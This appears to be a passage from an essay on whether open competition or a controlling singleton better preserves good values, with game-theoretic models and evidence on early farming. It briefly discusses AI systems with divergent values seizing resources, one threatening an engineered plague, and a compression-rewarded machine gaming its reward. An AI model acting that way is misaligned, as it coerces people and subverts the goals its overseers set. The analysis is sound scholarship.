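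The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, explains why such a tyranny might last. An ordinary dictatorship has to keep up with its neighbours in science and industry, so it must tolerate some independent thinkers. A worldwide one could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it safer, because a rule against all change is easier for officials to follow than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. So the lack of rivals that makes steering possible also removes a reason to govern well.

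The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, but he fears this could lead to tyranny, stagnation, incompetence, uniformity and an end to experiment and discovery. He compares the authority that would restrict competition to a guild or monopoly that keeps others out even when they would do the job better. People who argue for control usually imagine the version they favour, but they may get a different one.

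His most troubling comparison is with Cronus, the god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A ban on dangerous competitors works best while they are still weak, so the authority would have to act on a forecast, against newcomers that had not yet harmed anyone. Suppressing them would also remove the evidence that could prove the forecast wrong. Taxes and subsidies are gentler, but they raise the same problem if they are heavy enough to stop a new way of life from growing.

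### Hanson's warning

Hanson used to worry mainly that a world government would work badly. In *Will World Government Rot?* he accepts that it could suppress war, widen trade and deal with global warming. But he argues that without outside rivals, its politicians would be freer to fight over spoils, silence critics and entrench themselves. He also thinks it might rot, as large software systems do when they accumulate connections between their parts until any change becomes difficult, and their owners eventually replace them. Legal codes grow tangled similarly, and empires rise and fall. Biospheres and open industries seem to keep innovating, because new species and firms replace the old ones.

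The evidence for rot is suggestive but mixed. Hanson cites one finding that older firms grow more slowly, and another that a firm's risk of dying does not depend on its age. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Most of those states had rivals, so competition did not prevent this decline. It did let rivals replace them, but nothing could replace a world government. Hanson leaves open whether a world system would behave more like an empire or an industry, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

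More recently, he has come to fear that a world government would work well. He invented futarchy, a form of government in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, it might make a world government practical. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he imagines one that aims to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy. It might prevent any rival from arising while letting cultural drift "shrink us comfortably toward extinction". An incompetent government with the same goal would at least collapse and let someone else try.

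This is a strong objection to a singleton that would protect whatever its founders happened to value. Hanson believes those values are already drifting away from anything that helps a culture last, and a singleton would remove the outside competition that might correct them. The objection does not depend on his being right about fertility or the Amish. Anyone who thinks people in 1800 were badly wrong about slavery or women should be uneasy about giving any one century's views a permanent advantage.

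But Hanson admits in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that he can think of no more promising cure for cultural drift than a capable government with the right goal. He expects better governance to make some societies much more adaptive and others much less so. He thinks this variety would be useful in the long run, though the transition might be painful. A single government would remove this variety, and the outcome would depend on one choice of goals.

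He also sees a dilemma in how that choice would come about. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* he observes that policies already converge across the world without a world government, because the elites who make them share a culture. That shared culture makes joint decisions easier, but he thinks it also prevents the cultural competition that could correct them. A government of many distinct cultures would preserve the competition but would find it harder to reach agreement or persuade everyone of its right to rule. Federal states such as Switzerland and India show that some variety is compatible with a common government, though neither contains anything like the range of minds Bostrom imagines.

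One way to weigh these drawbacks is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. In an example from Goldstein and Salib, a well-meaning group seizes power to steer society towards a future half as good as the best possible, and has a 20% chance of success. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value is 10% of the best. Markets and democracy would be certain to achieve 45% of the best. The figures are invented, and Bostrom could reject the 45%, since he fears that competition may leave nobody to benefit. If competition would leave nobody, even a small chance of steering successfully could be worth taking. But a failed attempt could have negative value, because a lasting tyranny might contain a great deal of suffering.

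### Selection inside the government

A singleton ends competition between governments, but people inside it still compete for office, budgets and influence. The winners will shape what it does, and they may not be the people who care most about its original purpose.

Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, a model from political science in which a leader who wants to stay in power must satisfy a "winning coalition" of supporters. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 coins to spend. She can divide them among the coalition or clean up a river, which is worth two coins to every resident. If the coalition has 50 members, each would get 20 coins, so she pays them and leaves the river dirty. In a coalition of 5,000, each would get only a fifth of a coin, so cleaning the river is the better way to keep their support, as it is for any coalition larger than 500.

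Steering selection is a public project too, but most of its benefits would go to people not yet born. A dictator with a small coalition would have little reason to keep funding it. A democracy has a larger coalition, but future generations can't vote in it either. Goldstein and Salib suggest that people who expected to live for thousands of years would take more interest in the distant future. That would help if such people existed before the important decisions were made.

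Officials are under selection as well. A world government might have regional offices decide which businesses are eudaemonic enough for a subsidy, and promote the officials whose regions grow fastest. Officials who approve doubtful cases would then rise, and within a few rounds of promotion they would be running the department. The government could promote people for strictness instead, but then officials might reject new ways of life merely to look strict. Subsidised groups would also have money to spend on keeping their subsidies, whether or not they still deserved them.

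A machine with fixed goals might avoid this competition between officials. But it would strengthen Hanson's warning, because its designers would have to choose the right goals at the start, and later generations might be unable to correct them.

### Intermediate designs

Some proposals would restrict competition without giving one authority control over everything. They differ in which of Bostrom's three worries they answer.

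| Design | Imperfect property rights | Changing values | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition under enforced rules | Answered while courts and elections work | Mostly unanswered | Answered by compulsory taxes |
| A ban on a narrow class of agents | Partly answered, since the most dangerous rivals are gone | Unanswered for everyone the ban permits | Answered if every major power enforces the ban |
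| Protected regions | Answered while the region's defences or legal protection last | Answered only if the region can keep its own way of life | Answered if members pay for their own protection |

#### Competition under enforced rules

Goldstein and Salib want to extend the methods that liberal democracies already use. Governments would break up monopolies, tax activities that harm others, pay for public goods and redistribute income. In the far future, many planets might govern themselves within a hierarchy of federations, with fewer requirements at each wider level. Voters would only have to notice that things were going badly and remove the people in charge, without knowing the best outcome in advance. This safeguard is valuable if the long-run effects of a policy are as uncertain as Bostrom believes.

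Compulsory taxes solve the free-rider problem because nobody can leave the payment to others. The problem of changing values is harder to solve. The case for markets relies partly on theorems which show that, under certain conditions, competition leads to an efficient outcome, in which no one can gain unless someone else loses. These theorems take the participants and their preferences as given, so they don't predict which participants will exist later. An economy of unconscious modules could be perfectly efficient. Goldstein and Salib reply that markets can promote welfare, meaning the satisfaction of preferences, even if people's values never improve. They acknowledge that permanently fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of things like pleasure, art or friendship.

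They recognize that cheap copying would break democracy if every AI had a vote, because whoever could afford the most computers could buy an election. They suggest denying votes to AIs that merely carry out an owner's wishes, capping the share of votes that AIs hold, or limiting how fast they reproduce. Each of these rules would change what is fit, so each is steering in Bostrom's sense. A planet that ignored the limit on reproduction could outgrow the rest, so the limit would have to apply at the widest level of the federation, where the proposal has the fewest rules. A federation that enforced the limit everywhere would look much like Bostrom's minimal singleton.

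*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, offers a different rule for the same problem. It considers what should happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work) became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Forethought tentatively favours a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, with voting weights for each country that stay fixed as populations grow. Suppose two countries of 100 million people have equal weight, and one doubles its population every ten years for 50 years. It will have 3.2 billion people but still only half the votes, so it gains no power by growing. But each of its citizens will have one thirty-second of the voting power of a citizen of the other country, a tension Forethought acknowledges. A deadline for renegotiation might ease this tension, but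 it would also give the larger country a chance to demand more votes.

#### A ban on a narrow class of agents

Carlsmith's example is a ban on creating agents with power-maximising values, which treat growth as an end in itself. The ban would leave everyone else free to compete and need less control than a plan for the whole of society. Most people might accept it for the same reason they accept bans on biological weapons. But it is a small version of the remedy that Bostrom finds insufficient, and his worry about changing values applies to it too. Permitted agents could come to value growth a little more each generation without any single step clearly breaking the law.

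A narrow law would also fail to prevent the outsourcing scenario. The accountant never sets out to maximise power. She buys useful services from willing firms, and her last conscious act may be to approve a sensible contract. A law against that outcome would have to regulate ordinary trade, so it would no longer be narrow.

#### Protected regions

A society in a region that no one can invade can survive even if it grows slowly. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where the sea protected hunter-gatherers long after farmers had displaced most foragers on the continents. Distance might protect colonies in space in the same way, if attackers needed far more resources than defenders. Groups could even compete hard until they reached a safe place and then live as they wished, if they still wanted to when they arrived.

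The sea stopped protecting the Andamanese once ships improved. Indian law now forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, where one group still lives by hunting and gathering. The islanders' way of life continues partly because a much more powerful society has chosen to leave it alone. Bostrom fears eudaemonic agents would end up in the same position. Such protection may save a way of life from extinction, but its share of the world still shrinks as everyone else expands.

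Regions could be useful to a world government too. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself, to reduce the danger of one mistake ruining everything. This would restore some of the variety Hanson wants, if the government let regions depart from its own values and continue to change. The government would also have to decide what to do when a region mistreated its members, since a border that protects a region from conquest can also block outside help. A guaranteed right to leave would reduce that danger, but the region could then lose all its members to a richer world outside.

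## Would good values lose an open competition?

Bostrom's case for steering depends on the prediction that agents who spend part of their resources on art, leisure or other people's welfare will be outcompeted by agents who spend everything on growth. If the prediction is wrong, accepting competition would do little harm, because people with good values could compete as well as anyone else. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who study the long-run effects of AI, have argued that the prediction is mostly wrong.

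### Altruists who compete first and spend later

In 2012 Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Locusts need not win easily, because the Eudaimonians don't have to stop along the way to build happy societies. They can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and then turn their resources to welfare.

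The Eudaimonian probes need to carry only an instruction about what to do at the end. A probe that builds copies of itself already needs a vast store of software and star charts. Shulman guesses that the instruction might add a billionth to this data and slow travel by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and luck with meteorites would matter far more. The race also ends, because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach. Computers can check copies against one another, so the instruction is much less likely than a gene to mutate on the way.

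In *Why might the future be good*, Christiano (2013) makes a similar argument about competition in general. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people and someone who wants a universe full of copies of himself must both first survive, gather resources and defend them. If both plan well, selection does not favour one over the other. Christiano gives two reasons why selection has favoured some values in the past. Animals, people and organisations mostly follow short-term drives, so the ones that expand are those that happen to enjoy expanding. People also cannot pass on their values reliably, since children and new employees have values of their own. Both limits might disappear if people could build agents that plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly.

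Under those conditions, Christiano expects selection to favour patience. Patient investors end up with most of the wealth, as in Blume and Easley's model. People who care about the next century may have more children, or use their political influence to shape lasting institutions. Most present-day desires concern the near future of the person who has them, so he expects such desires to lose influence. He thinks the long-term preferences that remain will resemble people's stated moral beliefs. By his own standards, a compromise among these preferences might be 10 times worse than a world run on his values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

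A reader objected that such far-sighted agents might arrive too late, lack altruistic values, or be too inefficient to compete with messier designs. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people will handle it above 50% but below 90%.

### Egoists can be patient too

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that strategic altruists may survive but doubts they will dominate. Companies, armies and rich families already plan carefully for power, and he does not see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace these groups. If advanced AI turns out to determine the future, rich egoists will invest in it as well. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years will also be as patient as any altruist.

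Tomasik adds that much of today's kindness may be a by-product of emotions that selection has not yet removed. Cooperation between powerful agents should persist because it helps both sides, but concern for animals and other powerless beings lacks that mutual benefit. He distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because there is often an equally convincing argument for the opposite. His best guess is that the long-run balance of egoism and altruism will roughly resemble the balance among powerful people now.

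He is right that patience is not the same as kindness, and Christiano's argument shows only that kindness need not be a handicap. The two may disagree less than they seem to about the implications. Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because few others would set out to create large numbers of happy people. A small altruistic minority might therefore be enough for him, unless the other 99% of resources supported a great deal of suffering.

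### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later developed his idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have one.

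The assumption, applied to the long-run future, is that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no inherent disadvantage. Christiano's main example is a world where AI systems whose values differ from ours control 1% of the resources and people control the other 99%. People could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems, and each group could copy what those systems do. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, which would leave people with 99% of the total. People would copy the AI systems' pursuit of "flexible influence", such as money or territory, which they could later use for whatever they decided was worthwhile.

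The symmetry holds only if people care as much about the long run as the AI systems do. If the systems devote everything to long-run influence and people devote only a tenth of their resources to it, the systems' share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano thinks the assumption of equal concern is not strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point.

Human values could remain competitive even though human workers will not keep pace with advanced machines. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith explains how by distinguishing labour from the values that direct it and the things valued. When a parent hires a guard for her children, she supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what she values. Similarly, AI systems might do all the earning and fighting, while human values determine how to use the proceeds. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that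 values separate so neatly from the minds that hold them.

### What a small disadvantage adds up to

Copying a rival's strategy may still involve some small sacrifice, and small sacrifices can compound. Suppose that one group grows at 2% a year and another grows at 1.98% because it spends a little on other things. If growth compounds continuously, the ratio of the first group's size to the second's changes over *t* years by a factor of

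**e^(0.0200*t*) / e^(0.0198*t*) = e^(0.0002*t*)**

If the two groups start out equal, the faster one is about 2.7 times as large as the slower one after 5,000 years and about 22,000 times as large after 50,000. The slower group's share of the total falls to 27% and then to about 0.005%.

But neither group could keep growing for that long. At 2% a year, property that started as a single atom would exceed the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe in about 9,200 years. Some kinds of wealth can grow without using more matter, but territory cannot. The gap that matters is therefore the one between the two groups when they run out of room.

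The gap between the growth rates is 1% of the faster rate, so by the time the faster group has grown by a factor of F, the ratio between the groups has changed by a factor of only F^0.01. If the groups start at equal size and the available territory is a trillion times the size of either, they fill it after about 1,350 years, with the slower group holding about 43%. After that, the outcome depends on whether each group can keep its territory.

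| Years from the start | Slower group's share if holdings are secure | Slower group's share if the faster keeps its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 43% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 43% | 27% |
| 50,000 | 43% | 0.005% |

If holdings are secure, the growth rates stop mattering once the territory is full, and the slower group can use its 43% however it likes. If the faster group can keep buying or seizing territory at the same relative rate, its small advantage eventually gives it nearly everything. Whether holdings in space would be secure depends largely on whether defenders have the advantage there.

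The size of the sacrifice also matters. If the slower group spent enough to halve its growth rate to 1%, it would be a million times smaller than its rival by the time the rival had grown a trillionfold. A finite territory protects altruists who postpone nearly all their spending, but not those who spend heavily along the way.

### Rivals that burn what others want to keep

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false. He worries most about power-maximisers, rivals who want growth for its own sake. He also calls them "locusts", a nickname he came to regret because it makes them sound like pests.

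Most rivals want resources for some further purpose. Even an agent that wanted only to make paperclips would be reluctant to destroy a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, because it could have turned that galaxy into paperclips. It would therefore have a reason to agree with altruists not to race so wastefully. Power-maximisers would have no such reason, and would burn a galaxy to gain 1% more speed. Altruists who did the same would destroy what they were competing for.

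A 1% difference in speed could be decisive. Suppose the two sides set out on the same day from stars 10 light-years apart, and ignore the expansion of the universe. If the slower side heads directly away from its rival, it stays ahead for only 990 light-years. The faster side gets ahead sooner in every other direction, so the slower side can claim only a ball of space about 1,000 light-years across, a tiny part of one galaxy. If the difference were one trillionth, as Shulman assumed, the faster side would get ahead only after about 10 trillion light-years, far beyond the reachable universe. His conclusion therefore depends on how much extra speed an agent could gain by burning resources, which nobody knows.

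Shulman considers this kind of waste. He thinks the Eudaimonians would burn some resources too, wherever the extra speed gained them more than it used up. As the reachable universe filled, there would be less to gain by going faster, so they could stop burning resources and keep the last systems they settled. That would save part of the territory, but it would not help them where the power-maximisers had already arrived.

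Such rivals may also never exist. Carlsmith acknowledges that the assumption fails if even one possible set of values has an advantage, though real competition may never produce that set. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* predicts that agents who value spreading for its own sake will colonise more than agents who object to it, for example because they dislike polluting space. It adds that many other agents might colonise just to stop someone else from getting there first, which would narrow the gap. But selection could gradually turn ordinary agents into power-maximisers without anyone designing them.

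### Other advantages that altruists cannot copy

Ordinary moral constraints make some strategies hard for good agents to copy. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one willing to do both. This need not be a net disadvantage, because other agents will prefer to deal with someone they can trust. But it becomes a net disadvantage when a single betrayal gains the betrayer enough to settle the contest before anyone can respond.

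A more troubling possibility is that the most effective strategy itself causes suffering. If frightened workers were the most productive, a group would have to either fall behind or cause great harm by creating them in order to do good later. Carlsmith thinks a crueller political system might be more competitive than liberal ones. He notes that people take comfort from the success of liberal societies over the past century, but he thinks that period covers only a small sample of the possible systems.

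Agents who care about humans also have to keep them alive. Christiano points out that an AI system that doesn't care about humans could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat in return. (They might threaten its power supply instead.) He suggests that, in the extreme, people could go into storage and be revived after the danger had passed, though he expects that most would hate a world where this was necessary.

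Threats can also cancel out an advantage in numbers. In another of Christiano's examples, 99% of agents share one set of values and 1% share another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy, since it has much more to lose.

Competition may also favor agents that don't mind if their successors want different things, because they save the effort of preserving their values. Shulman's point about checking copies suggests that this effort could be small for software. It would be larger for a society that wanted its values to improve through reflection, because the society would have to tell improvement from corruption. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Christiano suggests that a slogan such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win more converts than a subtle set of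 moral views. People could protect themselves by avoiding outside arguments, but they would then miss good arguments too.

None of these disadvantages is certain, and some would apply only against certain rivals. A power-maximiser might have promises to keep or fragile allies of its own. But altruists would need to match every serious rival in all these respects, or at least keep any they can't match from growing large enough to matter.

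### Would a world of power-maximisers be worthless?

How much it matters if altruists lose depends on what replaces them. The usual fear is that hard enough competition removes everything that does not help an agent win. Carlsmith thinks such a world may be better than this fear suggests. Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep getting smarter. Their world might also keep changing as many kinds of agent adapt to one another, so it could be less monotonous than a universe of identical paperclips.

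Carlsmith treats consciousness as an open question. It may come with any mind that can model itself and the world, in which case intelligent competitors would have it. But useful work may not require such a mind, as in Bostrom's economy of specialised modules. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure, though he thinks an agent might feel some when it gets what it wants. Selection can also produce beauty, as when evolution made gazelles elegant by making them good at running, but he does not find missiles very beautiful and finds factories only "okay".

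Millidge (2026) is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. He points out that harsh competition has already produced creatures with values, including humans. He also notes that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean without any one species taking over. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common the others are. As one species spreads, its rivals and predators adapt to counter it, and other species gain.

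Millidge traces many human values to the advantages of cooperation. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, but it has to deter cheats. He thinks friendship supports cooperation, while anger and envy help people to punish those who exploit it. Play and curiosity help them learn. Ideas such as honour, justice and democracy then let larger groups cooperate. He expects societies of AI systems to invent something similar if certain conditions hold:

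- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain any one of them.
- Agents can gain by working together, and they can communicate well enough to arrange it.
- They meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- Cheating is possible but controllable. If nobody could cheat, many of the values that deter it would have no use.
- Agents cannot calculate the best moment to betray someone, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

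Millidge acknowledges that several of these conditions may not hold for advanced AI systems. Some systems might be far more powerful than others, merge instead of trading, or read one another's minds. They might also be clever enough to do without general rules and decide case by case whether to betray others.

A simple repeated game shows why equal power matters. Two agents each gain 3 points a round if they cooperate. An agent that cheats gains 5 points once, but the other stops cooperating, and both gain 1 point a round from then on. If *p* is the chance of another round after each one, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is worth more whenever *p* is above one half. But if the victim is too weak to retaliate, the cheat can take 5 points every round, so cheating is worth more whatever the value of *p*. Competition can therefore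 lead strong agents to respect one another while they exploit the weak. As a reader of Millidge's talk remarked, the way humans have treated other species is not encouraging.

Two readers of the forum version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, raise further doubts in their replies. The first can imagine an economy of machines with trust, reputations and alliances, but sees no reason to expect these to include humans, or even machines that have experiences. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, yet this reader thinks a world of only companies would be dead. The second distinguishes friendship from calculated cooperation. An agent that helps its allies only because it benefits will betray them when it stops benefiting, and this reader does not care whether that sort of cooperation survives. Millidge largely agrees. He says competition can produce goodness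 but does not always do so, and that cooperation among machines may neither include humans nor match what we think of as good.

The second reader also recalls an argument between the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Schmidhuber had suggested that a machine rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could earn far more reward by setting up sources that encrypt strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Science and art help with compression, but they are far from the best way to achieve it. Similarly, kindness may help agents gain power up to a point, but disappear once they find something that works better.

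### How much would open competition lose?

A reader of Carlsmith's talk on LessWrong thinks the danger from power-maximisers is smaller than he suggests. The reader thinks it is about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources in space first can defend them with little effort. On that estimate, allowing unrestrained competition with power-maximisers would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions that the loss is close to zero if defenders have the advantage and close to total if they don't.

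| Assumption | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The reader's figures: no loss if defenders have the advantage, total loss otherwise | 20% |
| The same, but a power-maximisers' world is half as good as a good one | 10% |
| The same, but their world is as bad as a good one is good | 40% |
| The reader's figures, but altruists lose half the territory in the race even if defenders have the advantage | 60% |

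The last row matters because an advantage in defence protects only the territory that altruists reach first, and a rival that burns galaxies for speed may reach most territory before they do. The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. The reader thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it.

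Even with the lower estimate, the reader does not recommend leaving competition unrestricted. The reader thinks serious restrictions on power-maximisers will be necessary if attackers turn out to have the advantage, and wants those restrictions in place while nobody knows whether attackers or defenders have it.

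## Does selection serve those who live under it?

An open competition could leave everyone in it worse off than before, including the winners, even if good values survive. This is because selection favours whatever does better than its rivals at the time.

### How the winners can lose

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, shows how this can happen. People meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are:

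- cooperators: 3*x*
- defectors: 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x*
- the whole population: 1 + 3*x* − *x*²

Defectors therefore earn 1 + *x* more than cooperators, whatever the mix. But the population's average payoff falls as defectors replace cooperators. Suppose 90% cooperate at first and each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff.

| Round | Share who cooperate | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Average payoff |
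|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

The average falls from 2.89 towards 1. By round 8, defectors make up almost the whole population, but they earn less than half of what cooperators earned at the start.

This is another case of frequency-dependent selection. The defectors' behaviour never changes, but their payoff falls as they run out of cooperators to exploit. Selection depends on how the two types' payoffs compare within a round, not on what the population used to earn, so it cannot correct the decline.

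Trees have a similar problem. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours takes some of their light, so forest trees put much of their growth into trunks. If they all stopped at half the height, they would get about the same light and save the wood, but any tree that grew taller would then shade the rest.

Frequency dependence doesn't always eliminate cooperators. Suppose two defectors who meet fight and each lose a point. Defectors then do better than cooperators only while more than a third of the population cooperates, so the share of cooperators settles at one third. Both types survive, but everyone averages 1 point when they could all have had 3. Selection can therefore preserve variety without making anyone better off.

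### How cooperation can win

Cooperation is nevertheless common among cells in bodies, ants in colonies and strangers in cities. Defenders of competition can fairly point out that selection produced much of it. In the game above, cooperators lost because people met at random and never met again, and changing either condition can let cooperators win.

Relatives often inherit the same dispositions, so cooperators who deal mainly with relatives meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. Suppose each person meets their own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets someone at random. Cooperators then do better whenever 2*r* exceeds (1 − *r*)(1 + *x*). If *r* is above one half, they do better whatever the mix. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's general rule for kin is that selection favours helping if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Full siblings have a relatedness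 of one half, so a gene for helping them can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost to the helper.

Selection of this kind might produce a real moral sense as well as a habit of helping relatives. *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Altruism* (Alger, 2022) describes a model in which selection acts on people's preferences. Under the preferences that last, a person puts some weight on what they would actually gain and some on what they would gain if everyone acted as they do. Alger calls the second part Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's test of whether you could will your rule to be a universal law. The weight on this part equals the relatedness between people who meet. In the game above, someone who gives it a weight of more than one half will cooperate even with a stranger they will never see again.

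Alger thinks our ancestors met the conditions for this, because they lived for a couple of million years in groups of roughly 5 to 150 adults with limited migration between them. But the same theory implies that if people compete mainly with their neighbours, selection can favour spite, a willingness to accept a loss to make a neighbour poorer. Another of her models suggests that hardship can weaken kindness even within families. In it, siblings farm separately and help each other after bad harvests. Selection leads them to put a weight of close to 0.5 on each other's success where conditions are good, but only about 0.2 where failed harvests are disastrous and effort yields little.

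Reciprocity can work between unrelated individuals. In the repeated game described earlier, two equals do better by cooperating if the chance of another round is above one half. Reputation can support cooperation even between people who meet only once, since others may help someone they know to be helpful. When an act of help takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 4, such cooperation can last if people know one another's reputations more than a quarter of the time.

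Both kinds of reciprocity protect only those who can return a favour or whose treatment affects someone's reputation. Chickens can't offer people anything in exchange for better treatment. They are very successful by the standard of fitness, having become the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, but many spend their short lives in crowded sheds.

### Selection between groups

Groups of cooperators can also outgrow groups of defectors, even though defectors do better inside every group. The Price equation can separate these two effects. With exact copying,

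**w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + the average of Cov(w, z) within groups**

Here *w* and *z* are an individual's fitness and trait, and *W* and *Z* are their group averages. The first term measures whether groups with more of the trait grow faster. The second measures whether individuals with more of it grow faster than others in their own group. Both terms weight groups by size. Cooperation spreads when the first term is positive and outweighs a negative second term.

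For example, in one of the two groups used to test Hayek's argument, 80% of people followed a rule that helped the group but slowed their own growth, and in the other 20% did. The second column shows what happens if the groups start out more alike.

| | Groups at 80% and 20% | Groups at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups | +0.036 | +0.004 |
| Within groups | −0.016 | −0.024 |
| Total | +0.020 | −0.020 |
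| Rule-keepers after one round, from 50% | 51.7% | 48.3% |

The benefits and costs of the rule are the same in both columns. What differs is how much of the variation lies between the groups. In this example, rule-keeping spreads if

**variation between groups / total variation > cost / benefit**

Keeping the rule lowers a person's growth factor by 0.1, but if the whole group kept it, everyone's growth factor would rise by 0.5. The rule therefore spreads only if differences between groups make up more than 20% of the total variation. They make up 36% in the first case and 4% in the second, so the rule spreads only in the first. The condition for spreading has the same form as Hamilton's rule, because people in groups that differ greatly from one another mostly meet their own type.

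Migration and the spread of defectors within each group both tend to make groups more alike. The spread of defectors is why the gain was only temporary when Hayek's groups stayed separate. Something has to keep renewing the differences between groups. In one simple model, a group splits in two when it reaches *n* members, and another of the *m* groups then dies out. If selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation can spread when the benefit divided by the cost exceeds 1 + *n*/*m*. The benefit must therefore be more than 1.5 times the cost with 100 groups of up to 50 people, and more than 101 times the cost with 10 groups of up to 1,000. This process works poorly in a world of a few very large societies, unless laws or imitation keep the members of each society alike.

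Even where selection between groups works, it favours cooperation within a group because that helps the group outgrow or defeat others. Soldiers who would die for one another, for example, are more dangerous to everyone else. Competition can therefore solve the problem of cooperation within groups but recreate it between them. Two tribes whose members cooperate perfectly may still face a prisoner's dilemma with each other, in which a tribe gets 3 points if both keep the peace, 1 if both go to war, and 5 if it launches a successful surprise attack.

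### The spread of farming

Farming is the main historical test of whether competition can make people worse off for a long time. Assadi finds it plausible that farming spread because it fed more people from the same land, even if it fed them less well. Suppose a valley can support 50 foragers or 500 farmers. Even if each farmer is sicklier and half as good in a fight, the farmers together are still five times as strong as the foragers.

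Farming could also have trapped people who took it up willingly. A band that planted a few crops might have eaten better for a generation or two, until the extra food made its population grow. By then, foraging could no longer feed everyone. As Assadi points out, Stone Age people also had no way to coordinate across the world to prevent the change.

He cites a 1991 genetic study by Robert Sokal and colleagues to support the competition account. Ancient DNA has since strengthened the case for Europe, where the first farmers descended mainly from Anatolian migrants. Migrants therefore brought farming to much of Europe, though in some regions local foragers adopted it themselves.

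Most of the evidence on health comes from bones and teeth. In a 1995 review that Assadi also cites, the anthropologist Clark Larsen concluded that adopting agriculture worsened people's oral and general health overall. Height is also a useful measure, because hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth. But height depends on genes too, and Europe's first farmers had different ancestry from the foragers they displaced.

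Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For 167 prehistoric Europeans, they compared each person's height, estimated from the long bones, with the height predicted from their DNA. People from the Neolithic, when farming arrived, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than expected relative to earlier foragers. By the Iron Age, people had regained 3.3 cm. When the researchers also adjusted for broader differences in ancestry, the Neolithic drop shrank to 2.8 cm and was no longer statistically significant. The study supports the older reviews but leaves the size of the decline in doubt.

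Skeletal evidence can also be misleading. A disease that kills within days leaves no trace on bone, while one that a person survives for years may leave several. More damaged bones could therefore mean more illness or better survival. Still, the evidence from bones, teeth and stature is mostly consistent. Farming populations could grow even if their members were less healthy, because settled women could wean their children earlier and have the next one sooner.

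Later gains complicate the verdict, because farming eventually supported cities, writing and modern medicine. World life expectancy is now above 70 years, about twice what anthropologists estimate for foragers. Around 4% of children now die before the age of five, whereas in most earlier societies, foraging or farming, roughly half died before adulthood. But farming is about 12,000 years old, and most of this improvement came in the last two centuries. Their descendants' longer lives did not compensate the hundreds of generations who lived in between, and nothing in the competition that spread farming ensured that the improvement would come.

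### A race into space

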